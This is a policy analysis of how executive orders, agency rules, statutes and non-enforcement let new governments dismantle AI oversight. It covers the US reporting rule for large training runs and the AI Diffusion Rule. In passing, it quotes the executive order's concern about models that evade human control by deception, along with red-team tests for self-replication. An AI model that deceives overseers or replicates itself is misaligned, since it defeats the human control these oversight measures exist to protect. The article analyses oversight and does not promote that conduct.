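# How government AI oversight bodies and reporting rules survive a change of administration

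## How oversight is created and how it can be undone

Governments oversee advanced AI mainly through public bodies that test AI systems and through rules that require developers to report what they are building. Most of these bodies and rules date from 2023 or later. Governments created some by executive decision and others by law, and that choice limits what a later government can do to them.

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a written instruction to federal agencies that included a duty on developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. His successor, Donald Trump, revoked it in *Executive Order 14148* (2025) on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. The same order revoked 78 presidential orders and memoranda in total, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It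 could not have ended a reporting duty that Congress had written into a statute, because repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress plus the president's agreement, or two thirds of each house without it.

### What anti-drift provisions are for

An anti-drift provision is a standing rule or body that keeps the standard for acceptable AI behaviour from slipping. It fixes in advance what developers report or what officials test, and who receives the results. Much of its value comes from repetition. In September 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were substantially above that trend. The figures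 came from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. Calculating a doubling time requires more than one measurement. Had the institute stopped testing in 2025, officials could still have tested a new model in 2026, but would have had no earlier results to compare it with.

People also get used to what they stop measuring. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Her *System Effects* recounts how NASA's engineers kept finding damage to the O-rings that sealed the booster rockets, but came to treat it as normal as the shuttle kept returning safely. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) highlights an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the idea to AI products whose known security flaws have not yet caused a widely reported disaster.

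The shuttle programme had also cut back its own reporting. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that, after a rule change in 1983, project managers no longer had to report flight safety problems and problem trends to the next level of management. On the first nine flights, engineers found one anomaly in the O-rings of the booster's field joints. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, more than half the missions had one. NASA had all of these data but did no trend analysis. Once someone assembled them, a quality manager testified, "the data just jumps off the page at you." The case supports including a named recipient in the definition, the part that is easiest to overlook, because a problem may go unnoticed if the measurements stay with the people who made them. The case applies less closely to AI, because shuttle flights used much the same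 hardware each time, while AI models change from one test to the next. This makes a series of AI results harder to interpret, even when it is complete.

### The ladder of instruments in the United States

The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* summarises work by congressional researchers, who observed during an earlier change of president that how easily a policy can be altered depends on how the government made it. The ways of creating AI oversight can be roughly ranked from easiest to hardest to undo.

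| Instrument | Who can undo it | By what step | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Either party | Giving notice, or ceasing to cooperate | At once, or after any agreed notice |
| Executive order | The president | A new executive order | A day |
| Body inside a department | The head of the department | An internal decision | Days to weeks |
| Proposed rule | The agency or the president | Withdrawal, or a halt to the work | Days |
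| Final rule | The agency, or Congress | A new rulemaking, or a resolution of disapproval | Often years for the agency, weeks to months for Congress |
| Statute | Congress | A new statute | Months to years, if it happens at all |

Courts can also strike down an order, a rule or a statute, on their own timetable.

A voluntary agreement, such as one that lets an agency test a company's model before release, lasts only as long as both sides want it. An executive order binds federal agencies and stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office. But the next president can revoke it immediately and without consulting the other branches of government, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide for members of Congress. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked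 the order in February 1993, George W. Bush undid that revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in January 2009. Each reversal came within weeks of an inauguration. Congress can also cancel many orders, but it seldom does. Richards cites an estimate that it has modified fewer than 4% of them.

Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. In a January 2025 order, Trump told two White House officials to review all actions agencies had taken under the revoked documents and to rescind, replace or amend those actions where appropriate. The order left intact any authority that agencies hold by law. If an agency had already used its own statutory powers to finish a regulation, that regulation would have remained in force until someone repealed it.

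A testing centre inside a department has little protection of its own. Federal agencies must normally consult the public before they change a binding rule, but the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025) lists agency organisation, management and personnel among the exceptions. A cabinet secretary can therefore rename a centre, change its task, move its staff or close it, all without consulting the public. If Congress has named the centre in a statute, the secretary cannot abolish it but may keep wide discretion over how it works.

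The next two rungs are stages of notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule with legal force. A proposed rule binds nobody, and a new administration can stop it on the first day. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden each halted unfinished rules within days of taking over from the other party. An agency can generally withdraw even a completed rule until the office of the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, opens the text to public inspection, typically one business day before publication. After that, the agency must go through notice and comment to rescind the rule, as a federal appeals court held in 2022.

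After that, a rule is harder to undo. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies regulate, treats the repeal of a rule as rulemaking, so an agency that wants to remove a final rule must normally propose the repeal, take comments and issue a new final rule. Febrizio, writing on Biden's reversals of Trump-era rules, says this process "often takes years". The agency must also be ready to defend the repeal in court, which means explaining why it changed course, addressing earlier factual findings that contradict its new position, and weighing the interests of those who had relied on the old rule.

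Agencies can sometimes avoid the full procedure for changing a rule. If a final rule has not yet taken effect, they can often delay it briefly. In January 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency postponed 30 rules by 60 days, arguing that there was no time to consult. Courts treat suspending a rule as equivalent to amending it, so a long delay normally needs the full procedure. Agencies may skip public comment for "good cause" or where a rule concerns military or foreign affairs, and some use interim final rules, which take legal effect without prior comment. An exception that lets an agency make a rule without prior comment may well let it repeal the rule the same way.

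Congress can undo a recent rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act. Both houses can pass a resolution of disapproval by an expedited procedure, and if the president signs it, the agency may not reissue the rule in substantially the same form without new legislation. Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration* calculates that, at the 2025 transition, this power covered rules from after 16 August 2024. A final rule completed in the closing months of a presidency is therefore less durable than final rules usually are.

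Oversight is hardest to undo when it is set by statute. Codification means writing into statute a body or duty that had rested on an executive decision, so that the president can no longer change or end it alone. Congress codified a series of executive orders imposing sanctions on Russia, and Richards notes that a president can now end those sanctions only through the procedure in the statute. A state statute can also be preempted, which means that federal law displaces it even though the state legislature has changed nothing.

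### The British equivalents

Britain has no close counterpart to the executive order, and ministers can do much of what a US president does with one just by deciding to. A minister can start or end a voluntary arrangement with AI companies. If no Act of Parliament (the equivalent of a statute passed by Congress) establishes a unit inside a department, the unit is only a part of that department, and ministers can change its task, move it or close it.

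Prime ministers also rearrange whole departments. The UK government (2007) defended this power by arguing that a prime minister must be able to reorganise "without undue delay", and said that written statements were the usual way of accounting for it to Parliament. The statement can come after the change. In one dated 24 July 2024, less than three weeks after Labour replaced the Conservatives, the prime minister told members that the housing department had a new name as of 10 July (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2024). A new leader of the same party can reorganise just as quickly. On Andy Burnham's first full day as prime minister in July 2026, the government announced that it would close the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Global Government Forum, *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’*, 2026). Responsibility for the AI Security Institute passed to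 the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*).

Transferring powers that a statute has given to a particular minister requires some legal paperwork. The UK's *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975* allows the government to transfer such powers, or dissolve a department, by Order in Council, a formal order that the monarch makes on ministers' advice. Two transfer orders from May 2025, listed in the UK Parliament's *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 All work packages*, followed a procedure in which the order is already law when it reaches Parliament and stands unless either House votes against it.

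Repealing an Act in Britain takes another Act, but this is easier than repealing a statute in the US. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot block them. In the US, the party opposing the president may control one house of Congress, and most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A hostile British government must still find parliamentary time and argue for repeal in public, but a statute gives less protection against a government that has the votes to repeal it.

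British specialists differ on how freely prime ministers should be able to reorganise departments. *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (White and Dunleavy, 2010) favours keeping that power so that governments can respond to new problems. The Institute for Government's *Reshaping government* recommends that Parliament scrutinise and vote on substantial restructures. In Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* ("MoG" stands for machinery of government), Patrick Diamond and Vijay Luthra point to a universities and innovation department that lasted only from 2007 to 2009. They argue for writing the purpose of one of Burnham's new bodies into statute so that it survives the next prime minister. They also say that some departments, such as the tax authority, have lasted because they had a strong institutional rationale, so statute is not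 the only thing that helps a body survive.

### Why legal existence does not bring money

Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An authorization is a law that establishes or continues an agency or programme, and it may suggest how much to spend. An appropriation is a separate law that provides the money, for stated purposes and usually for a limited period. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* states that an authorization on its own provides no funding. If Congress then appropriates too little, the agency still has its statutory duties but cannot carry them out.

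A department can pay for a unit that no statute mentions out of funds for its general work, for as long as the department and Congress allow. An appropriation does not need a dedicated authorizing law, because a statute that gives an agency functions requiring money is enough. An executive order is a weaker basis because, under House rules, it counts as an authorization only if it derives from a statute that authorizes both the order and the spending.

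Congress can also forbid spending on a particular purpose. It repeatedly barred money for a Legal Examining Unit under Franklin Roosevelt's 1943 order without revoking the order. A similar ban can stop an agency from enforcing a regulation, normally until the funding law expires, but the regulation remains in effect. In Britain, the Commons votes money to whole departments, so ministers can shrink a unit inside a department without a vote on that unit.

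### Existence, mandate, means and output

A body or rule can survive in one respect and fail in another, so its existence, mandate, means and output need to be assessed separately. It exists if it still stands in law. Its mandate is the task that the law or the government of the day assigns to it. Its means are its money, staff and leadership. Its output is what it collects or publishes, such as developers' reports or test results.

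NASA's later history shows that an oversight office can survive while its work weakens. After the Challenger accident, the agency set up a safety office at headquarters and data systems to track anomalies over time. Vaughan writes that budget cuts followed, NASA reduced its safety staff and gave more of the work to contractors, and the trend analysis deteriorated. The office still existed in 2003, when the agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating debris strikes as routine.

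Suppose a parliament passes a law that creates a Model Testing Office and requires it to do whatever work on advanced AI the minister directs. For two years the office has 60 staff and a budget of 20 million, tests every major new model for its ability to assist cyberattacks, and publishes the results twice a year. Then a new government takes power. It does not change the law, but the minister directs the office to advise small firms on buying AI software, and the next budget cuts its funding to 1 million. The director resigns, the minister appoints no successor, and the four remaining staff publish nothing.

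The office still exists, since the law that created it is still fully in force. But its mandate no longer includes testing, its budget would not cover any, and its output has stopped. If, two years later, a developer releases a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks, the most recent official test result to compare it with will predate the change of government.

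## The US reporting rule for large AI training runs, 2023 to 2025

In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies training or planning to train the largest AI models, and from owners of the biggest computing clusters. The Commerce Department ran one mandatory survey under the order, then proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finished the regulation when Trump returned to office and ended the reporting duty on his first day.

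### What companies had to report

The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the secretary 90 days to impose the reporting duty on companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". These are AI models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a wide range of uses. They also perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include models that make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or chemical weapons, and models that can evade human control by deception. A model met the definition even if the version given to users had safeguards.

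The order required companies to report three kinds of information. The first was their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated intruders. The second was who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters) and how the companies guarded them, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the companies had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on these tests, companies had to include any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

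In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that carried out the order, added a fourth kind: any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS presented this catch-all as part of the mandate, but section 4.2 of the order does not contain it.

The order based its thresholds on computing because a company can estimate how much a training run will use before it starts, when the model's abilities cannot yet be measured. These thresholds were to apply until the secretary replaced them. BIS proposed changes in September 2024.

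| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre, with networking above 100 Gbit/s | More than 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 300 Gbit/s and no single-site condition |
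| Frequency | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly |

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a specialised model trained on genetic or protein data could be dangerous at a much smaller size. The networking figure measures how fast the machines in a cluster exchange data, in gigabits per second, and distinguishes a cluster built to train one large model from a warehouse of unconnected servers. Any individual or organisation with a qualifying cluster had to report it, along with its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models on it.

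### A power that Congress had already granted

Section 4.2 rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president influence domestic industry for national defence. Its best-known powers, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), let the government put its own orders ahead of those from a company's other customers and offer loans or purchases to expand production. A less prominent section lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when needed to administer the Act. Congress specified that this includes studies of how well US industry can support the national defence. Executive Order 13603 had already delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

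The duty on AI developers therefore depended on both a law and an executive order. Congress had given the president the power to question industry, but only Biden's order instructed anyone to put these questions to AI companies.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

BIS sent its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau could do this without writing a new regulation. But the survey covered only a single point in time, and the order called for continuing reports.

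The rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 would have required a company to email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. The emails would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The bureau would reply with detailed questions covering all four kinds of information, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to respond to a follow-up question, unless the bureau gave it longer.

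A company that had reported once and then had nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. If it last reported activity on 15 July 2025, it would have sent confirmations until 15 April 2027. This was probably the most useful detail in the proposal, because without it officials could not have known whether a company had stopped doing large training runs or just stopped reporting them.

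The rule covered every US citizen and permanent resident, every organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, but nearly all of them fell below its thresholds. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

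The public would not have seen the reports, because the Defense Production Act bars the government from disclosing information gathered this way unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. Officials could have compared the reports from one quarter to the next, but outside researchers could not have checked their conclusions.

### How early officials would have learned of an August run

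Take a cluster exactly at the threshold, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Training does not use all of that capacity, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At 40% use, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and the time it needs to reach the training run threshold is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

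A cluster ten times as powerful would need less than three days. The original cluster would pass the lower biological threshold in about 42 minutes.

Suppose the rule is in force and a company plans to use the threshold cluster for a run from 1 to 30 August 2025. If it has this plan by 15 April, it must include the run in that day's notice, which covers everything planned until 15 October. If BIS sends its questions immediately, the answers are due by 15 May, eleven weeks before training starts. If the company does not decide on the run until May, it reports on 15 July and its answers may not arrive until 14 August, midway through training.

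A run decided on late could have gone unreported for longer. If a company had decided on 20 July to start a run on 1 August, its notice would not have been due until 15 October, 46 days after the run ended. The proposal was also ambiguous about whether that notice had to include the run. Its explanatory text covers activities from the past quarter, which would include the August run, but the draft regulation requires companies to identify activities planned for the next six months, so a company could have argued that a finished run did not belong in the notice. Such late decisions are unlikely for runs of this size, which take a lot of preparation, and the company would have had to report the cluster anyway. Still, a final rule would have needed to close the gap, especially as faster clusters shorten the runs.

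### Objections to the rule

The Defense Production Act is a law about what industry can supply, but critics argue that presidents have used it for much else. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes how a wartime statute became a general-purpose tool of economic intervention under both parties as the meaning of national defence expanded. Grabow objects to subsidies for favoured industries, but the objection also applies to reporting. Many large AI models are commercial products for offices and consumers, and a law meant to keep factories ready for war is an odd basis for asking whether a model can copy itself to other computers. A president who wants safety reports can ask Congress for a safety law.

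Some of the widening, though, is in the statute itself. The Act's definition of national defence now covers homeland security, space and "any directly related activity" as well as military production. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, traces this change to the end of the Cold War, which prompted a rethinking of what national security meant.

BIS defended each of its questions as relevant to military supply. It argued in the Federal Register that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI models. These companies would need the most capable models to stay competitive, so the government had to know how many US companies were building such models. BIS said the government needed test results because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military equipment, and security details because an enemy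 might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces relied on. It also argued that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who would use the same kind of model to develop weapons.

That is a good answer for questions about who has the models and the hardware, which resemble the bureau's ordinary surveys of production and technology. It is weaker for tests of whether a model can replicate itself or help with biological weapons. The results of such tests are mainly useful for preventing harm, and the bureau linked them to industrial supply by saying that the government might later decide to invest in countermeasures. But the Act's wording favours the bureau, because it leaves the president to judge what information is "necessary or appropriate". No court had the chance to rule on a final version.

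Another objection to using computing power as the trigger is that it measures what goes into a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. If engineers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations becomes one of 7.5 × 10^25 and drops below the threshold, although the risk is the same. The proposal also defines training to include both the initial phase and later fine-tuning, but does not specify whether their operations are added together, so it is unclear whether two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each would have triggered a report.

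A company can know how much computing power a training run will use before it begins. BIS would have used that number only to decide whom to question, and would have judged the risk from the answers. The threshold also spared small firms, because it was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all models then in use, according to BIS. The order required the secretary to update the thresholds regularly, which partly answers the point about efficiency, but only if the secretary does so. A threshold left unchanged for several years would cover more and more ordinary models while missing efficient ones that deserved attention. On balance, the threshold seems defensible as a first filter, but much less so if it stays fixed.

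### What the revocation ended and what it left

BIS stopped accepting comments on 11 October 2024 and did not issue a final rule in the 101 days left before the inauguration. The revocation of 20 January 2025 is one line of Executive Order 14148 in the Federal Register (2025), listed between orders on COVID-19 vaccination and sanctions in the West Bank. The order's opening statement of reasons covers diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and regulation, but does not mention AI.

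Three days later, Trump gave reasons specific to AI in Executive Order 14179, also in the Federal Register (2025), which describes existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. He ordered a second review, by three White House officials, of what agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Until those changes were final, agencies had to grant every exemption the law allowed. The order sets a 60-day deadline for revising two named memoranda on agencies' own use of AI, but it does not name the survey, the companies' answers or the proposed rule.

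The continuing duty to report ended with section 4.2, because nothing else required the secretary to impose it. It is unclear whether the bureau kept, used or destroyed the answers from 2024, which neither of Trump's orders mentions. The statutory confidentiality rule did not depend on Biden's order, so revoking the order did not open the answers to the public.

BIS does not appear to have issued a final version of the proposed rule (RIN 0694-AJ55), and there is no clear sign that it formally withdrew the proposal. It could have recorded a withdrawal in the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that withdrawn rules appear there among the "completed" actions. A formal withdrawal would make little practical difference, because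 the proposal cites the revoked order as part of its legal authority and takes most of its questions from that order. An administration that wanted such a rule would probably have to start again.

In section 4.2, Biden also directed the secretary to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign person rented their machines to train a large model. He relied on emergency powers under a national emergency over cyberattacks that dates from 2015. The instruction to write the rules is no longer in force, but the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which includes a letter from Trump to the Speaker of the House, confirms that the emergency remains in effect.

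The bureau likewise still has the power to run surveys, but it has lost the mandate to question AI developers regularly. The Congressional Research Service still treated the older delegation order as current in August 2026, and in November 2026 Newsroom America reported that the bureau and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to industrial 3D printing. On AI developers, the bureau has collected only one set of confidential answers, in 2024. If the proposed rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, its schedule would have called for eight rounds of notices by December 2026.

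Finishing the rule before the change of administration would have slowed the new administration, though perhaps not by much. A final rule could still have rested on the Defense Production Act and the older delegation, but Congress could have disapproved it under the Congressional Review Act because it would have come so late. The bureau could also have granted exemptions or declined to enforce the rule, as it later did with the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation. California has since put reporting duties for large developers into a state statute.

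### The expiry of the Defense Production Act

Even a duty based on a statute can end without a repeal vote if the statute has an expiry date. Most of the Defense Production Act has one, and Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few permanent sections, which do not include the one that lets the government demand information from companies.

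The temporary sections of the Defense Production Act lapsed after 30 September 2025, as they had from October 1990 to August 1991. Congress revived them through a funding law that Trump signed on 12 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). That law extended them only to 30 January 2026. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence policy act to extend them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 in one sentence of a stopgap funding bill. The bill passed both houses by wide margins and became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

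If BIS had completed its rule, companies' notices for 15 October 2025 would have fallen due during the six-week lapse, when the power behind them had expired. The bureau could still have asked for the reports, but its authority to require them would have been doubtful, even though neither Congress nor the president had decided that the reporting should stop.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the temporary sections to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service reported that the Senate had no matching bill as of mid-August. Under the reporting rule's proposed schedule, the next notices from AI developers would have been due on 15 January 2027, five weeks after the temporary sections are currently set to expire.

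## The AI Diffusion Rule: a published regulation left unenforced

BIS did not finish its reporting rule before Trump took office, but it did publish another AI regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of Biden's term. The rule limited exports of AI chips and of the most compute-intensive AI models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration told its officials not to enforce it. The administration did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. This suggests that publishing the reporting rule in time would not have protected it.

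### Chip limits, conditions and model weights

BIS required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted many sales depending on the destination. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's summary, describes three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could not buy them. Most countries were in the middle tier and faced limits.

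Buyers in the middle tier could get small quantities without a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, each could receive up to 26.9 million units a year of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing power. The White House equated this to about 1,700 advanced chips. A company that wanted to build larger data centres could apply for approval as a trusted operator, which would let it buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027 if it accepted strict security and reporting conditions. The reports would have shown BIS where large amounts of computing power were accumulating, so the Diffusion Rule was partly a reporting rule.

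BIS also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. The restriction covered only closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, and used the same training-compute threshold as Biden's executive order, 10^26 operations. Developers could send these weights to allied countries. In middle-tier countries, companies based in an allied country could store them in data centres that met strict security standards, but BIS would normally refuse other licence applications.

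### From publication to repeal

BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as an interim final rule, without taking comments first. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. BIS explained that companies needed time to study the rule and comment on it. The delay also meant that no one had to comply while Biden was president, and that Trump's officials had 115 days to decide what to do with the rule before its first obligations began.

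On 13 May 2025, two days before the public comment period closed, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it. The bureau promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

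A press release cannot change the text of a regulation, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that no notice had yet appeared in the Federal Register. AP's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* treated the rule as already rescinded.

BIS took 18 months to publish that notice. The government's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 included a plan to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but the reviewing office announced on 13 March that the bureau had withdrawn it. The reason is unclear. BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule as part of a new regulation, *Addressing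 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, when the old rule had been in the regulations for 22 months. In the new regulation, the bureau wrote that the old rule "has never been enforced".

The long gap left exporters unsure whether an older licence requirement still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and to those companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains that BIS had moved part of this requirement to a different section of the regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which officials then stopped enforcing. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026,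 more than a year later, that the requirement had remained in full force. An exporter that had shipped chips without a licence to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore may have broken the law, and Greenberg Traurig advised such exporters to consider reporting themselves.

### The dispute over the rule's merits

The administration argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD had warned that the limits would push those countries towards Chinese suppliers, and seven Republican senators made the same argument in April 2025. The European Commission welcomed the change. The rule's list of allies included only 10 of the EU's 27 members and left out Poland, a NATO member, which faced chip limits.

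The Biden administration based the rule on intelligence assessments that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyber operations. If so, it matters who holds the computing power to train such models. According to Jenner & Block, the administration also wanted to stop China from evading existing controls and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

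The complaint about allies seems justified. But the worry about chips leaking to China through third countries has held up well, because the Trump administration came to share it. In the November 2026 rule, BIS cited the risk of diversion in requiring licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all of which had been in the middle tier. This supports controls on particular countries more than limits on most of the world.

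### What non-enforcement takes

Kessler ended the rule's practical effect by instructing his staff not to enforce it. He did not have to propose a rule change, take comments or prepare a defence for court. The licence requirements that began on 15 May 2025 were still formally binding, but the bureau responsible for penalising violations had publicly promised not to do so.

US courts rarely order an agency to enforce its rules. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, which it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals, partly because an agency must choose how to spend limited resources. It allowed exceptions, for example where a statute specifies when the agency should act or where the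 agency has in effect abandoned its statutory duties. BIS was still licensing chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act, which also authorized the rule, so a claim of abandonment would have been hard to make. The Act also exempts the bureau's work from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act under which people usually sue agencies.

A challenger would also have needed standing, the right to bring a case. Standing requires a concrete injury to the challenger that the government's conduct caused and a court order could remedy. A fear that exported chips will help a hostile state build weapons is not enough, because the general public shares it. Even a measurable financial cost may not be enough. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, although they had shown that the policy cost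 them money.

The most plausible plaintiff against BIS would have been a business that lost out from non-enforcement, such as a data centre company in an allied country whose rivals in middle-tier countries could now buy chips without limit. The big American companies had little reason to sue. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* reports that Nvidia welcomed the decision and that AMD's chief executive told senators the company was happy about it.

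### How formal repeal differs

Agencies must put the repeal of most final rules through notice and comment, but BIS could probably have repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 by publishing a single document. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice about a different export rule, cites a section of the 2018 Act that lets the bureau make such changes without prior notice and comment.

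BIS left the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced, but it published a suspension of another rule, which had extended export restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates in September 2025. The suspension, published that November, was initially for one year, and BIS has since prolonged it to 10 January 2027.

| | Non-enforcement | Published suspension | Formal repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials do | Tell staff not to enforce the rule | Publish a rule that puts the old one on hold | Publish a rule that deletes the old one |
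| Legal status of the old rule | In force | On hold, often until a set date | Gone |
| How a later government revives it | Withdraws the instruction | Ends the suspension or lets it expire | Makes a new rule |
| Example from BIS | AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Affiliates rule, November 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, November 2026 |

The bureau took 18 months to do something it could have done at the start, probably in part because non-enforcement had removed most of the urgency. Non-enforcement is even more useful for an ordinary rule, because it frees companies from the rule while the agency slowly repeals it.

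### The reporting rule on the same path

Suppose BIS had put its reporting rule into effect on 1 January 2025. Companies planning a large training run would have sent their first notices on 15 January. Even if the bureau had sent its questions that day, the companies would have had until 14 February to answer, more than three weeks into Trump's term. An instruction not to enforce the rule could have stopped those answers before BIS received any test results under it.

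Suing over that instruction would have been even harder than suing over the chip rule. Non-enforcement would have spared every covered company the same paperwork, so no competitor could easily claim an injury. Outside groups can sometimes sue over information they are legally entitled to see, but these reports were confidential. Formally repealing the reporting rule might have taken somewhat longer than repealing an export rule, because the Defense Production Act normally requires at least 30 days of public comment on a regulation.

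The reporting rule covered few companies, put no limit on sales and gave foreign governments little to object to. A new administration might have tolerated it for those reasons, but that seems unlikely given that Trump revoked the underlying order on his first day.

If the reporting rule had been published in time, cautious companies might still have kept reporting while the duty remained law, and a later government could have resumed enforcement without starting a new rulemaking. But legal existence alone did little for the AI Diffusion Rule. For 18 of its 22 months, BIS had the staff and power to apply the rule but was under orders not to, so there was no output to pass on to the next government.

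### The statute stayed usable

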